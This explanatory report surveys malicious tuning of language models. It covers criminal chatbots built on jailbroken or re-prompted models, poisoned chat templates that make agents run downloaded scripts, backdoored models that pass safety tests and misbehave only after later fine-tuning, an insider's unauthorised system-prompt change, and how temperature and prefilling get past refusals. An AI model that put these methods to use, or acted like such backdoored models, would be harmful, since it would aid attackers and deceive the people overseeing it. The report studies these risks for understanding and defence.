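# Malicious tuning of language models: who alters models to cause harm, how they do it, and how easy it is

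## What is a malicious tuner, and what can one change in a language model?

In early October 2026, Hugging Face, a website where people publish and download AI models, took down an altered version of the language model GLM-5.3 that had been advertised by its maker for offensive hacking (Stokel-Walker, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). The Chinese company Zhipu AI built GLM-5.3 and let anyone download it, so whoever altered it didn't need access to the company's computers.

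A malicious tuner is someone who deliberately changes a model's settings, instructions or weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds) to make it behave harmfully. The phrase has no fixed technical meaning, and researchers usually name the act rather than the person. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of why defences wear away, uses "malicious finetuning", while *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses "harmful fine-tuning". Both terms cover only further training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "tampering", which also covers interference with the numbers a model computes internally while it works. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent definition of a fine-tuning attack, since some papers mean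 a hidden trigger and others mean a general loss of refusals.

"Malicious" describes the tuner's motive, which is hard to infer from the altered model alone. People also remove safeguards (the trained refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to stop a model from helping with harm) for research, or because refusals annoy them.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token it knows, and a short formula turns the scores into probabilities:

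probability of a token = exp(score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the model can choose. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, including the model's own, so an answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal.

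The model computes the scores using its weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as layers of connected nodes, with each weight setting the strength of a connection. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model predicts tokens across a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. The result is called a base model, and it will continue almost any kind of text. It has also learned things the developer would not want it to repeat, because no developer can check that much text in full, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues note in *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model* (2024).

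After pre-training, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of such requests paired with refusals. They may also collect ratings of its answers and reward refusals. Both methods adjust the same weights that store everything else the model has learned, so that a request resembling the harmful examples raises the scores of the tokens that begin a refusal. Most of what the model learned in pre-training remains, which is why Huang and colleagues call safety training "a delicate veil". The description fits less well when a developer kept dangerous material out of pre-training, because the model then has less dangerous knowledge to hide.

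### The parts a tuner can alter

Several controls change a model's behavior without changing its weights. One is the **system prompt**, text that the deployer places before the conversation, typically to give the model a role and some rules. The model processes this text as tokens, like the rest of the conversation, but is trained to treat the system prompt as standing instructions.

**Sampling settings** control how the model draws its next token. If two candidate tokens have scores two points apart, the higher-scoring one is about 7.4 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, but only 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always picks the higher-scoring token. Other sampling settings discard improbable tokens before the draw.

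A **chat template** is a small piece of code that lays out a conversation as one continuous text, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Refusal training normally uses one such layout, so the model learns to refuse in conversations laid out that way. A template can also insert text that the user never sees.

**Quantisation** is a borderline case of tuning. It stores each weight with fewer binary digits, for example 4 instead of 16, which shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size and lets a large model run on a home computer. It involves no training, but it rounds every weight, which can shift the model's behaviour slightly. Most people who quantise a model only want a smaller file.

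**Fine-tuning** means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. When training on examples, the software computes the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens in the example, and then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Thousands of these adjustments can turn a general model into a legal assistant, and the procedure is the same whatever the examples contain.

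Updating every weight of a large model takes expensive hardware. Training a **LoRA adapter** avoids most of that cost. The tuner freezes each original table of weights, W, and trains two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA instead of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, which is 1/256 as many. The tuner can share the adapter as a small separate file, and anyone with the original model can load it on top.

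### Who can change what

How many of these parts a person can reach depends on how the developer releases the model. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale that runs from models nobody outside the company can use to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The steps in between are, in order, apps, API access (using the model on its provider's servers through code) and fine-tuning services. The scale doesn't cover the company's own employees, who may have more access than any customer.

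| Position | What this person can change | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user of an app | Their own messages, sometimes a few stated preferences | The provider sets everything else, watches for abuse and can close the account |
| API developer | The system prompt and some sampling settings; on some services, the first words of the model's answer (prefilling) | The provider keeps the weights, the filters and the logs |
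| Customer of a fine-tuning service | All of that, plus the training examples, and through them the weights of a custom copy | The provider runs the training and can inspect both the data and the result |
| Holder of the weights | Everything: settings, template, precision, weights, any filters around the model | Only hardware, skill and the law |
| Employee who controls a deployment | The system prompt and filters for every user at once, possibly the weights too | The employer's access controls, reviews and logs |

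The fine-tuning customer decides what the model learns but never possesses the model. Huang and colleagues assume that this customer picks the data, while the provider picks the training method and its settings and may filter the data first. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an AI agent that examines the customer's dataset, among other evidence, and can detect harmful fine-tuning before the new model goes into service. They also warn that a dataset can do damage while being only implicitly harmful, so inspecting the data helps but can miss some attacks.

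Nobody else controls how the holder of a model's weights tunes it. *A Few Steps Further* assumes an attacker with full control of the data, the training objective and the number of updates, which is what anyone who downloads a model has. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have the same freedom. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of that kind as of December 2025.

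People outside the five positions can also corrupt a model. Wang and colleagues describe contributors who add poisoned examples to data that others will train on, and hired trainers who sabotage a custom model before delivering it. Li and colleagues describe attackers who publish a corrupted adapter for strangers to load.

### Three aims

Most malicious tuning that researchers study tries to **remove refusals**. The tuner wants answers the model could already give but declines to.

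**Adding harmful ability** is different because the model has to get better at something, such as answering questions about a dangerous subject accurately or breaking into computers reliably. The same training run can change both willingness and skill, sometimes in opposite directions. *Token Buncher* (2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning small Qwen and Ministral models for harm. Training on harmful example answers made the models comply but reduced their general competence. Training by reward made them comply more readily and give many more correct answers on complex harmful tasks. The comparison shows that training by reward preserves skill better, but not that either method creates skill the original model lacked.

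A tuner may instead **plant behaviour that harms later users**. The tuner and the user are then different people, and the model has to seem normal so that the user doesn't notice. Li and colleagues list stealth among the attacker's goals, along with persistence through later training. Often the planted behaviour appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase or topic. Fine-tuning can also be the trigger. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes a model that performs well on safety evaluations and misbehaves only after its new owner fine-tunes it on their own harmless data.

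A cruder case came to light in November 2026. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports Malspark's analysis of five malicious uploads in GGUF, a file format popular for running models at home. Three tried to make AI agents (programs that let a model take actions on a computer) fetch a script from the internet and run it, using methods that included manipulated chat templates. The other two carried a Windows Trojan, which is ordinary malware stored in a model file, whereas a doctored template changes what the model itself does. Hugging Face disabled all five uploads, but copies that people had already downloaded remained on their computers.

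### Jailbreaks and accidents

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. It doesn't change the model, so the next user meets the same refusals as before. Li and colleagues exclude jailbreaks from their survey because no weights change. Rewriting the system prompt is harder to classify, since a system prompt is also only text. In practice, the difference is that a jailbreaker writes to the model as a user, while someone who rewrites the system prompt or the template has taken over the role of whoever deployed it.

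Customers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data. For this reason, a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, examined benign as well as adversarial fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues think unintentional cases are more common than malicious ones. Hossain and colleagues separate the two by intent, calling tampering accidental if it aims to improve performance on a legitimate task and malicious if it aims at harmful or unrestricted behaviour. Intent cannot be read from the weights, so a hosting site that tests two models with the same missing refusals cannot tell which came from a careless company and which from a criminal.

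### Willingness, ability and opportunity

For a model to contribute to a completed harm, it must answer rather than refuse, it must be able to give an answer that works, and someone must be in a position to use that answer. Removing refusals changes only the first condition.

Suppose a hypothetical model complies with 5% of harmful requests and is able to carry out 40% of them. If it is equally able to carry out the requests it accepts and those it refuses, it gives working help on 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of requests. Removing its refusals raises this to 1.00 × 0.40 = 40%, a twentyfold increase, without adding any capability. A model that can do none of the tasks would still give no working help after its refusals were removed.

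The assumption fails for real models in both directions. Refusal training tends to focus on the most dangerous requests, so the few that a model still answers may be the mild ones. Tuning can also damage a model. If removing the refusals cut its ability from 40% to 25%, the tuned model would deliver 25%, not 40%.

Tests of GLM-5.3 have measured both factors. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. According to Stokel-Walker, the researchers also found that the model built working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts and, in a separate set of tests, complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were gone. These figures come from different tests and cannot simply be multiplied,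 but they suggest that the model's ability limited browser attacks more than its refusals did. They also suggest that removing refusals entirely would help an attacker who already knew the simple techniques only a little, by a factor of at most about 1.6. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which reports that the same attacks failed against its own safeguarded models and has an interest in that contrast because it sells competing models.

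Open-weight models are also becoming more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The opportunity to cause harm depends mostly on factors outside the model. A fraudulent message does harm only if someone sends it and someone else believes it. Carrying out a plan for a physical attack takes materials, money, skill and enough time to act before anyone intervenes. Opportunity also involves marginal risk, which is how much harm the modified model makes possible beyond what other available tools already allow. A tuner gains almost nothing by extracting information that a search engine would have supplied.

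### What the usual measures count

Most published tests report either the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests a model complies with, or the refusal rate, which is the share it declines. The two need not add up to 100%. If a model refuses 30 of 200 requests and complies with 150, its refusal rate is 15% and its attack success rate is 75%; the other 20 answers may be evasive, garbled or off-topic.

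Results depend heavily on who or what judges the model's answers. A crude method is to search them for stock phrases of apology. StrongREJECT, which Hossain and colleagues use, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is. They found that the rise in this score after tampering had correlations of 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54 with the rises on three other safety tests, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A different test could therefore plausibly reverse the ranking of two models.

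The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on how many times each prompt is tried. *SafeTune* (2026), which searches for model configurations that make answers less harmful, found that 102 of 137 prompts drew at least one harmful response from a small Qwen model. Counting "at least one" is generous to an attacker. A model that complies on 5% of single tries will comply at least once in thirty independent tries about 79% of the time, and both figures describe the same model accurately.

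Neither rate measures harm. A judge without expertise may give full marks to convincing instructions that would fail, and a model can reach an attack success rate of 100% on questions whose answers are in any public library. Hossain and colleagues found that tampering without any limit on lost competence can produce models that look very harmful by StrongREJECT but may be unable to give practical help. They therefore excluded any tampered model whose score on MMLU-Pro, an exam of general knowledge and reasoning, had dropped by more than 10%. This rule removes models that tampering has broken, but it doesn't test whether the remaining ones are good at a particular harmful task.

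## Who modifies models for harm, and why?

Rewriting a model's instructions takes little more than typing, while retraining it takes hardware, data and some skill. Many people who use AI for crime rewrite the instructions or buy access to a model from someone else, and outsiders often can't tell what a seller has done to the model.

The quality of the evidence varies with who collected it. Courts and government agencies can compel people to hand over records, but they have published little about who alters models. AI companies can read the logs of their own services but cannot monitor models running on other people's computers. Security companies obtain samples and test the products, but they sell protection against what they find, so they have a reason to exaggerate the threat. Forum advertisements are weak evidence because they prove only that someone is trying to sell something.

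### Sellers of criminal chatbots

A seller can tune a model, give an open-weight model a new system prompt, or resell access to a commercial model with a prompt that gets past its refusals. The buyer sees much the same chat window in each case.

| Service | Model underneath | What the seller seems to have done | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J, open-weight | Used an open model, perhaps with further training | Weak |
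| WormGPT variant (October 2024) | Mixtral, open-weight | Adapted an open model, by prompt, tuning or both | Fair on the model, poor on the method |
| WormGPT variant (February 2025) | Grok, commercial | Resold access with a jailbreaking system prompt | Fair |
| Nytheon AI | Several open-weight models | Added a new system prompt | Good |
| Kriminal (2026) | Mainly Grok | Resold access with a jailbreaking prompt | Good |
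| Luciferus (2026) | Possibly Qwen, open-weight | Altered an open model or gave it a new prompt | Weak |

WormGPT, which made the trade famous, cost from €60 a month to €5,000 for a private installation, according to Enterprise Security Tech, which reports that it closed in August 2023 after the journalist Brian Krebs named its developer. The developer, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023) that he had turned to hacking forums in 2017 because his parents needed money. WormGPT was defended on its sales channel as "uncensored, not blackhat" (blackhat is slang for criminal hacking), and he later added some restrictions. Sola Fide (2026), a secondary source, identifies the underlying model as GPT-J, which was released in 2021 without refusal training. If that identification is right, the developer had no refusals to remove.

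Other sellers then reused the WormGPT name. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* describes two later versions, both sold by subscription through Telegram chatbots. The security company Cato Networks tested them and traced one to Mixtral and the other to xAI's Grok. In The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Cato's researchers say the Grok version appears to be a wrapper, a program that forwards the customer's messages to somebody else's model. Anyone can download Mixtral, so the other seller could have retrained it, but identifying the base model doesn't show whether they did. The OECD incident database entry, *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025), is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and adds no new evidence.

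Cato learned more about Nytheon AI, a dark web service. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* reports that Cato's researchers found a system prompt of about 1,000 tokens instructing the models to ignore content policies and play an immoral hacker. Nytheon AI is the clearest example of an open model given new instructions.

The criminal AI tool Kriminal runs on other companies' models, though its operators advertised it on a crime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown, the business arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes, showed this in August 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reported. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes how its researchers read the code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser. The code listed the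 suppliers by name, next to links to the pages where the operators top up their credit. Grok handled all the ordinary chats. A second supplier, which passes requests on to many models, provided Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. The price list also offered Anthropic's Claude for long documents, though the code didn't show how the operators got access to it. Kriminal added a single block of text to every request, telling the model to disregard its limits.

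The researchers also asked the chatbot what it was, and it answered Grok 4. ThreatDown treats this as only suggestive, since operators can make a chatbot give any answer they like, and the code listed versions of Grok 3. The billing links are much better evidence, because the operators publicly denied having these suppliers and had no reason to invent them. ThreatDown is less convincing when it calls the product frontier AI for $12.99 a month, because the models listed in the code date from 2024 and early 2025, and $12.99 buys about 200 messages. ThreatDown also ends the page by warning readers that they have six months to prepare and inviting them to download a report.

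Luciferus, an uncensored AI service, is harder to classify. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 24 August 2026 Sophos, another security company, found it advertised on a hacking forum. The seller claimed to run a proprietary model with 120 billion weights. Sophos could not verify this and judged, with low confidence, that the service runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Markovic writes that tools like Luciferus lack safeguards from the start. But Alibaba trains its Qwen chat models to refuse many harmful requests, so if Sophos is right, either the seller got past those refusals or someone else had already removed them.

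When Sophos asked the cheapest tier of Luciferus for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an intruder control someone's computer, it supplied source code and an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, so the test does not show whether it works. The forum post listed subscriptions at $35 to $75 a month, while the seller's website listed different tiers at $22 to about $47. The post also offered a private model trained on the buyer's data, which would be fine-tuning for hire, but so far the advertisement is the only evidence of this service.

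Sellers have a financial reason to exaggerate how much tuning they do. *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary of earlier research on the market, reports that services built on models fine-tuned for malicious output cost more, and that one service took in more than $28,000 in two months. A seller who only writes a prompt can charge the same premium if buyers believe the model was fine-tuned. In Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, Chester Wisniewski of Sophos says that scammers often scam other would-be scammers, especially beginners who rely on ready-made tools. But some sellers are open about what they use. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) describes a darknet assistant whose own announcement named a version of ChatGPT as its base.

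Maor (2026), writing for Cato, followed a Russian-speaking seller called Trim who began in March 2026 with a forum post on getting Claude Opus to write malware. By June, Trim was marketing a finished hacking platform but had neither built nor stolen a model. ReliaQuest reviewed discussions on dark-web forums and likewise found that most criminals were trying to misuse existing models rather than build their own.

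### Criminals who use the models

The best evidence about users comes from records they left behind by mistake. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026), by Cisco's Talos security researchers, draws on logs of what criminals typed into AI coding tools. One Spanish-speaking criminal set up an agent with the persona of a black-hat hacker and told it to look for weaknesses in an app on Telegram. The model refused. He spent a long time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. Someone else had already removed that model's refusals, so he only needed to know where to find it.

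A Russian-speaking fraudster changed an assistant's instructions rather than its weights. He wrote into its permanent memory that all his targets were approved and that it should not refuse, so every new session began with that text. This still fits the broad meaning of malicious tuning.

Most of the people Talos studied needed neither trick, because the model usually complied when they said they owned the system they were attacking or were taking part in a security competition. Talos also found that results depended heavily on the user's skill. Beginners produced crude tools they couldn't repair or improve, while experts built sophisticated ones. For many criminals, then, an uncensored model reduces the effort of persuading the model to help but doesn't supply the expertise they lack.

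But the sample probably understates the use of altered models. Commercial AI tools leave prompt logs on the user's machine, and Talos saw only the logs that careless users had exposed. Someone who runs a downloaded model carefully may leave nothing to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found criminals on underground forums sharing techniques and scripts for cheap alternatives to the paid chatbots.

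### State-linked groups

An intelligence service has more reason than most criminals to keep its work off a foreign company's servers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that logging deterred attackers from using commercial models because an investigation could later expose their methods and targets. A capable open-weight model removes that risk. He estimates that eight high-end chips could run GLM-5.2 privately, and thinks that training it to accept any request should be trivial. He expects both criminals and states to take advantage of this, but gives no example of a state doing so.

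There is little public evidence that states tune models. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). The warning carries weight because governments have access to secret intelligence, but it was a forecast. Saxe cites the espionage campaign that Anthropic has described in most detail, which Anthropic could see because it ran on the company's own hosted model.

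The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 hid text about nuclear weapons inside a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that examine code, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). The group presumably hoped that the defender's model would read the text and refuse to continue. This method is easy to confuse with tuning, but it changes what the model reads rather than the model itself, and it works only if the model's refusals are intact.

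### Insiders

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

xAI gave its explanation in a statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot that answers posts on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's internal policies. xAI already had a review process for such changes, which the person got around, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized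 modification'* notes. The company promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, according to IT-Online.

The insider needed the right access and very little technical skill. xAI did not name the employee, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, and nobody outside the company can check its account. The prompt dictated an answer on a political subject, which looks deliberate, but the motive is unknown. xAI had also blamed a rogue employee in February 2025, after Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

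No one can tell from a model's output whether the person who altered it meant harm. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) connects that July 2025 episode to a directive in the system prompt, which xAI then removed. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. A careless instruction can therefore produce answers as offensive as a malicious one would.

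### People who plant flaws in shared models

Anyone who can open an account on a hosting site can upload a corrupted model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the scan of Hugging Face that found the five malicious uploads mentioned earlier. They came from two accounts, one of which first published models with a Windows trojan hidden at the end of the file, where nothing would run it. Only later did that account change the chat template so that the model's replies would include the command to unpack the trojan. This took patience and a good knowledge of the file format. The motive is inferred from the malware, which gives its operator control of the victim's computer.

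ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that both accounts labelled their uploads "uncensored" or something similar to attract people who wanted models without refusals. Less skilled people may soon be able to do the same. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that published fake models containing code to steal passwords. The agent ran the code on its own machine and exposed its operator's secrets. The security company JFrog found no sign of any real victims.

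### People who remove refusals for other reasons

Some of the demand for models that don't refuse comes from security work. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company wanted a model to help it analyse the attack, but leading Western models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. It turned to GLM-5.2, according to a Hacker News report quoted in a social-media thread started by Luxas. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the researcher Samuel Hunter suggests that police forces might use a modified model to simulate a terrorist attack. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a registered start-up that, unlike Kriminal, sells models that have actually been tuned. It removes refusals from the weights and offers the models to security testers, with logs for auditing.

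Others want privacy, or fiction that a commercial chatbot won't write. Safeguards against helping real murderers can also block a novelist trying to write a convincing one. NPR reported that several people on X described using altered models to produce pornography. The commercial service Venice markets itself on privacy and freedom from censorship. Certo's *Unleashed AI* found people recommending Venice on hacking forums for illicit use, so some customers can want the same feature for different purposes than the company does.

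Philipp Emanuel Weidmann objects to models refusing requests at all. He develops Heretic, a program that automatically removes refusals, and told Stokel-Walker in an interview for *Transformer* that it "turns a model into an answering machine." He told NPR that a very small number of companies now decide what is acceptable, which he finds intellectually stifling. He also thinks existing power structures will become permanent if powerful people can use unrestricted models and everyone else can't. These are his own accounts of his motives, but they are consistent with his giving the program away and defending it under his own name.

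### When does publishing make someone responsible?

Weidmann answers the charge of helping criminals by saying that AI models are tools and that criminals use tools. This is a good reply to the accusation that he shares the criminals' aims, but a weaker one to the complaint that he could foresee the misuse, because people can be responsible for risks they knowingly create as well as for harm they intend. How responsible a publisher is depends on how likely and serious the misuse is, what good the publication does, and whether the publisher could have reduced the risk without losing that good.

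A model is easier to judge when its maker declares its purpose. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, and the GLM-5.3 version it removed was labeled for that purpose. Yet Stokel-Walker found another altered GLM-5.3 from the same maker still on the site, without that label. Hugging Face did not explain the difference. If the label decided the removal, a maker can satisfy the rule by choosing a blander name, although the label does affect who seeks out the model.

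Defenders of publication can argue that it adds little, because criminals could remove the refusals themselves. According to the law firm Akerman, a *Financial Times* journalist did so with Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals yourself still differs from handing out finished models on a mass scale. The criminal in the Talos logs switched to a ready-made model when the first one refused, which supports Woodward's point. If removal has become so easy that any single altered model matters little, some of the responsibility shifts to the makers of the removal tools.

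Engberson argues in *On Heretic and the Fragile Morality of LLMs* that such tools reveal how brittle a model's safeguards already were. That argument justifies research that demonstrates the weakness, and perhaps a tool that lets developers test for it. It is a weaker justification for releasing yet another altered model, which teaches developers nothing new. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research laid the scientific basis for removing refusals by editing weights, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

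The law has so far been applied only indirectly. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, relaying a Reddit post, reports that Weidmann's project took down its altered versions of Meta's Llama models after a notice sent on Meta's behalf. A project can comply with such a notice without anyone deciding whether it is to blame for what strangers did with the files.

Responsibility also depends on how much control someone keeps over the altered model. A company that runs it on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, so it remains responsible for what it lets continue. Someone who publishes the weights can do neither once others have copied them, and therefore has to weigh the likely misuse before uploading. The risk depends on what the model can do. Removing the refusals from GPT-J's successors in 2023 released mostly clumsy text, whereas the same few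 minutes of work on a model that can write working browser exploits gives everyone who downloads it a much more dangerous tool.

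## Which settings weaken safeguards without any retraining?

A tuner can get harmful answers out of some models without changing the weights. Refusal training makes a refusal the most likely reply to a harmful request, but it rarely rules out all other replies. Run-time settings, the choices someone makes when running a model, affect how often those other replies appear. Any paying customer can change some of these settings, but others require access to the weights.

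### Sampling settings

Softmax, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities, divides every score by the temperature, T. In an invented example, a model has only two ways to open its reply to a harmful request: refusal, with a score of 4, and compliance, with a score of 0. The chance of compliance is exp(0 / T) ÷ (exp(4 / T) + exp(0 / T)), or 1 ÷ (1 + exp(4 / T)), which is 1.8% at a temperature of 1 and 11.9% at a temperature of 2. Refusal remains more likely at both temperatures, but someone who draws ten independent replies has about a 17% chance of getting at least one compliant answer at the lower temperature and a 72% chance at the higher one.

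Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens before the draw. *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a collection of machine-written text, defines top-k as keeping only the k most probable tokens, and top-p as keeping the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p. These settings interact with temperature. With top-p at 0.95, the model in the invented case could never comply at a temperature of 1, because refusal alone accounts for 98.2% of the probability. At a temperature of 2, refusal accounts for only 88.1%, so compliance stays in the draw.

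In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked models by varying their sampling settings. For each harmful request, they tried 49 combinations of settings and drew eight answers from each, 392 in all. They used one trained classifier to pick the answer that looked most harmful and another to judge whether that answer complied with the request. They reported success on 89% of requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that uses an automated search to find a string of characters to add to the prompt.

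That comparison is unfair to GCG, which got one answer per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that if a model complies with a request just 1% of the time, 392 tries will produce at least one success about 98% of the time. They repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 requests. A single answer was harmful about 20% of the time under all settings except the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose as the settings were loosened.

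Both results can hold because a higher temperature spreads the chance of a harmful answer over more requests. If half of requests succeed 40% of the time and the rest never do, the average success rate is 20%, and ten tries at each will get a harmful answer to about half of them. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, the average is the same, but ten tries at each will get a harmful answer to about 89%. So a higher temperature mainly helps an attacker who is willing to try repeatedly and can recognise a useful answer.

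Newer models still have this weakness, though in a milder form. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, including the recent Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, on 2,650 prompts. It first recorded which prompts each model refused when it always took the most likely token, then raised the temperature to 2. On average, 91.9% of the refusals survived a single draw. Over ten draws, the share of refused prompts that produced at least one coherent answer other than a refusal ranged from 14.5% to 38.2%. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal on each draw, the share would have been about 57%. The lost refusals must therefore cluster on certain prompts, although some of them were just garbled text. The lowest survival rate in the study, 84%, came from Qwen3.8-27B on a set of prompts that includes jailbreaks, so newer and larger models were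 not consistently safer. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so not every lost refusal is dangerous.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that four models with 7 to 12 billion weights made less stable decisions at higher temperatures, even though their average compliance was lowest at 1, the highest temperature tested. Larsen suspects that some of the drop in compliance is incoherent text that no longer engages with the request. Llama 3.1 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 5.1% of harmful prompts at a temperature of zero and on 23.6% at a temperature of 1. The instability was concentrated in borderline areas, affecting 89% of copyright requests but none of the 15 about self-harm. A test that mixes borderline requests with the most harmful ones can therefore overstate how much temperature weakens safeguards against the latter.

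Temperature also matters for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that even after its safety training, attacks succeeded more often as sampling became more random, and that temperature had the largest effect.

### Why the first few tokens matter so much

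If a model starts its reply to a harmful request without refusing, it can go on to comply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced this to refusal training, which they found acts mostly on the first few tokens.

The researchers paired harmful questions with harmful answers and fed each answer, token by token, to a base model and its refusal-trained version. At every position, they used KL divergence to measure how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differed. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the gap was large at the first few tokens and then shrank. Once a harmful answer was under way, the refusal-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

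The team also tested the reverse by forcing the base models to begin their replies with a few words of refusal. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1% for the Llama 2 base model, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model. In ordinary writing, a refusal is usually followed by more refusal, so the base models had already learned to continue one. A developer can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to open with a refusal.

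The arithmetic is simple:

chance of a harmful answer = chance of a compliant opening × chance that a compliant opening leads to a harmful answer

Suppose refusal training cuts the chance that a model begins a harmful answer to 0.1%, but leaves a 90% chance that it continues one already begun. The model then gives a harmful answer 0.09% of the time, which looks excellent in a test. But anyone who can supply the opening raises that rate to 90%.

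Safety training stays shallow because of the text developers train on. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to commit a crime and then refuse halfway through. When developers instead reward or penalise the model's own replies, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever begins a harmful answer, so developers have almost no harmful text to penalise later in the reply.

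More than two years later, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. However, Howard and colleagues used the numbers inside a model at the end of the prompt, before it had written a word, to predict almost perfectly whether it would refuse. The model has thus computed a good deal about the request before it answers, but the link between that computation and the later tokens remains fragile, since those tokens also depend on the reply's opening words.

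### Prefilling

A user can weaken safeguards by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply or reasoning for the model to continue. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can do this, since the software just adds tokens to a text. Some API services also offer it, mostly so that customers can force a format such as a table or code.

Qi and colleagues gave the Llama 2 7B chat model the beginning of a harmful answer and let it continue. The continuation was harmful 42% of the time when they supplied five tokens and 57% when they supplied forty, so the first few tokens accounted for most of the effect.

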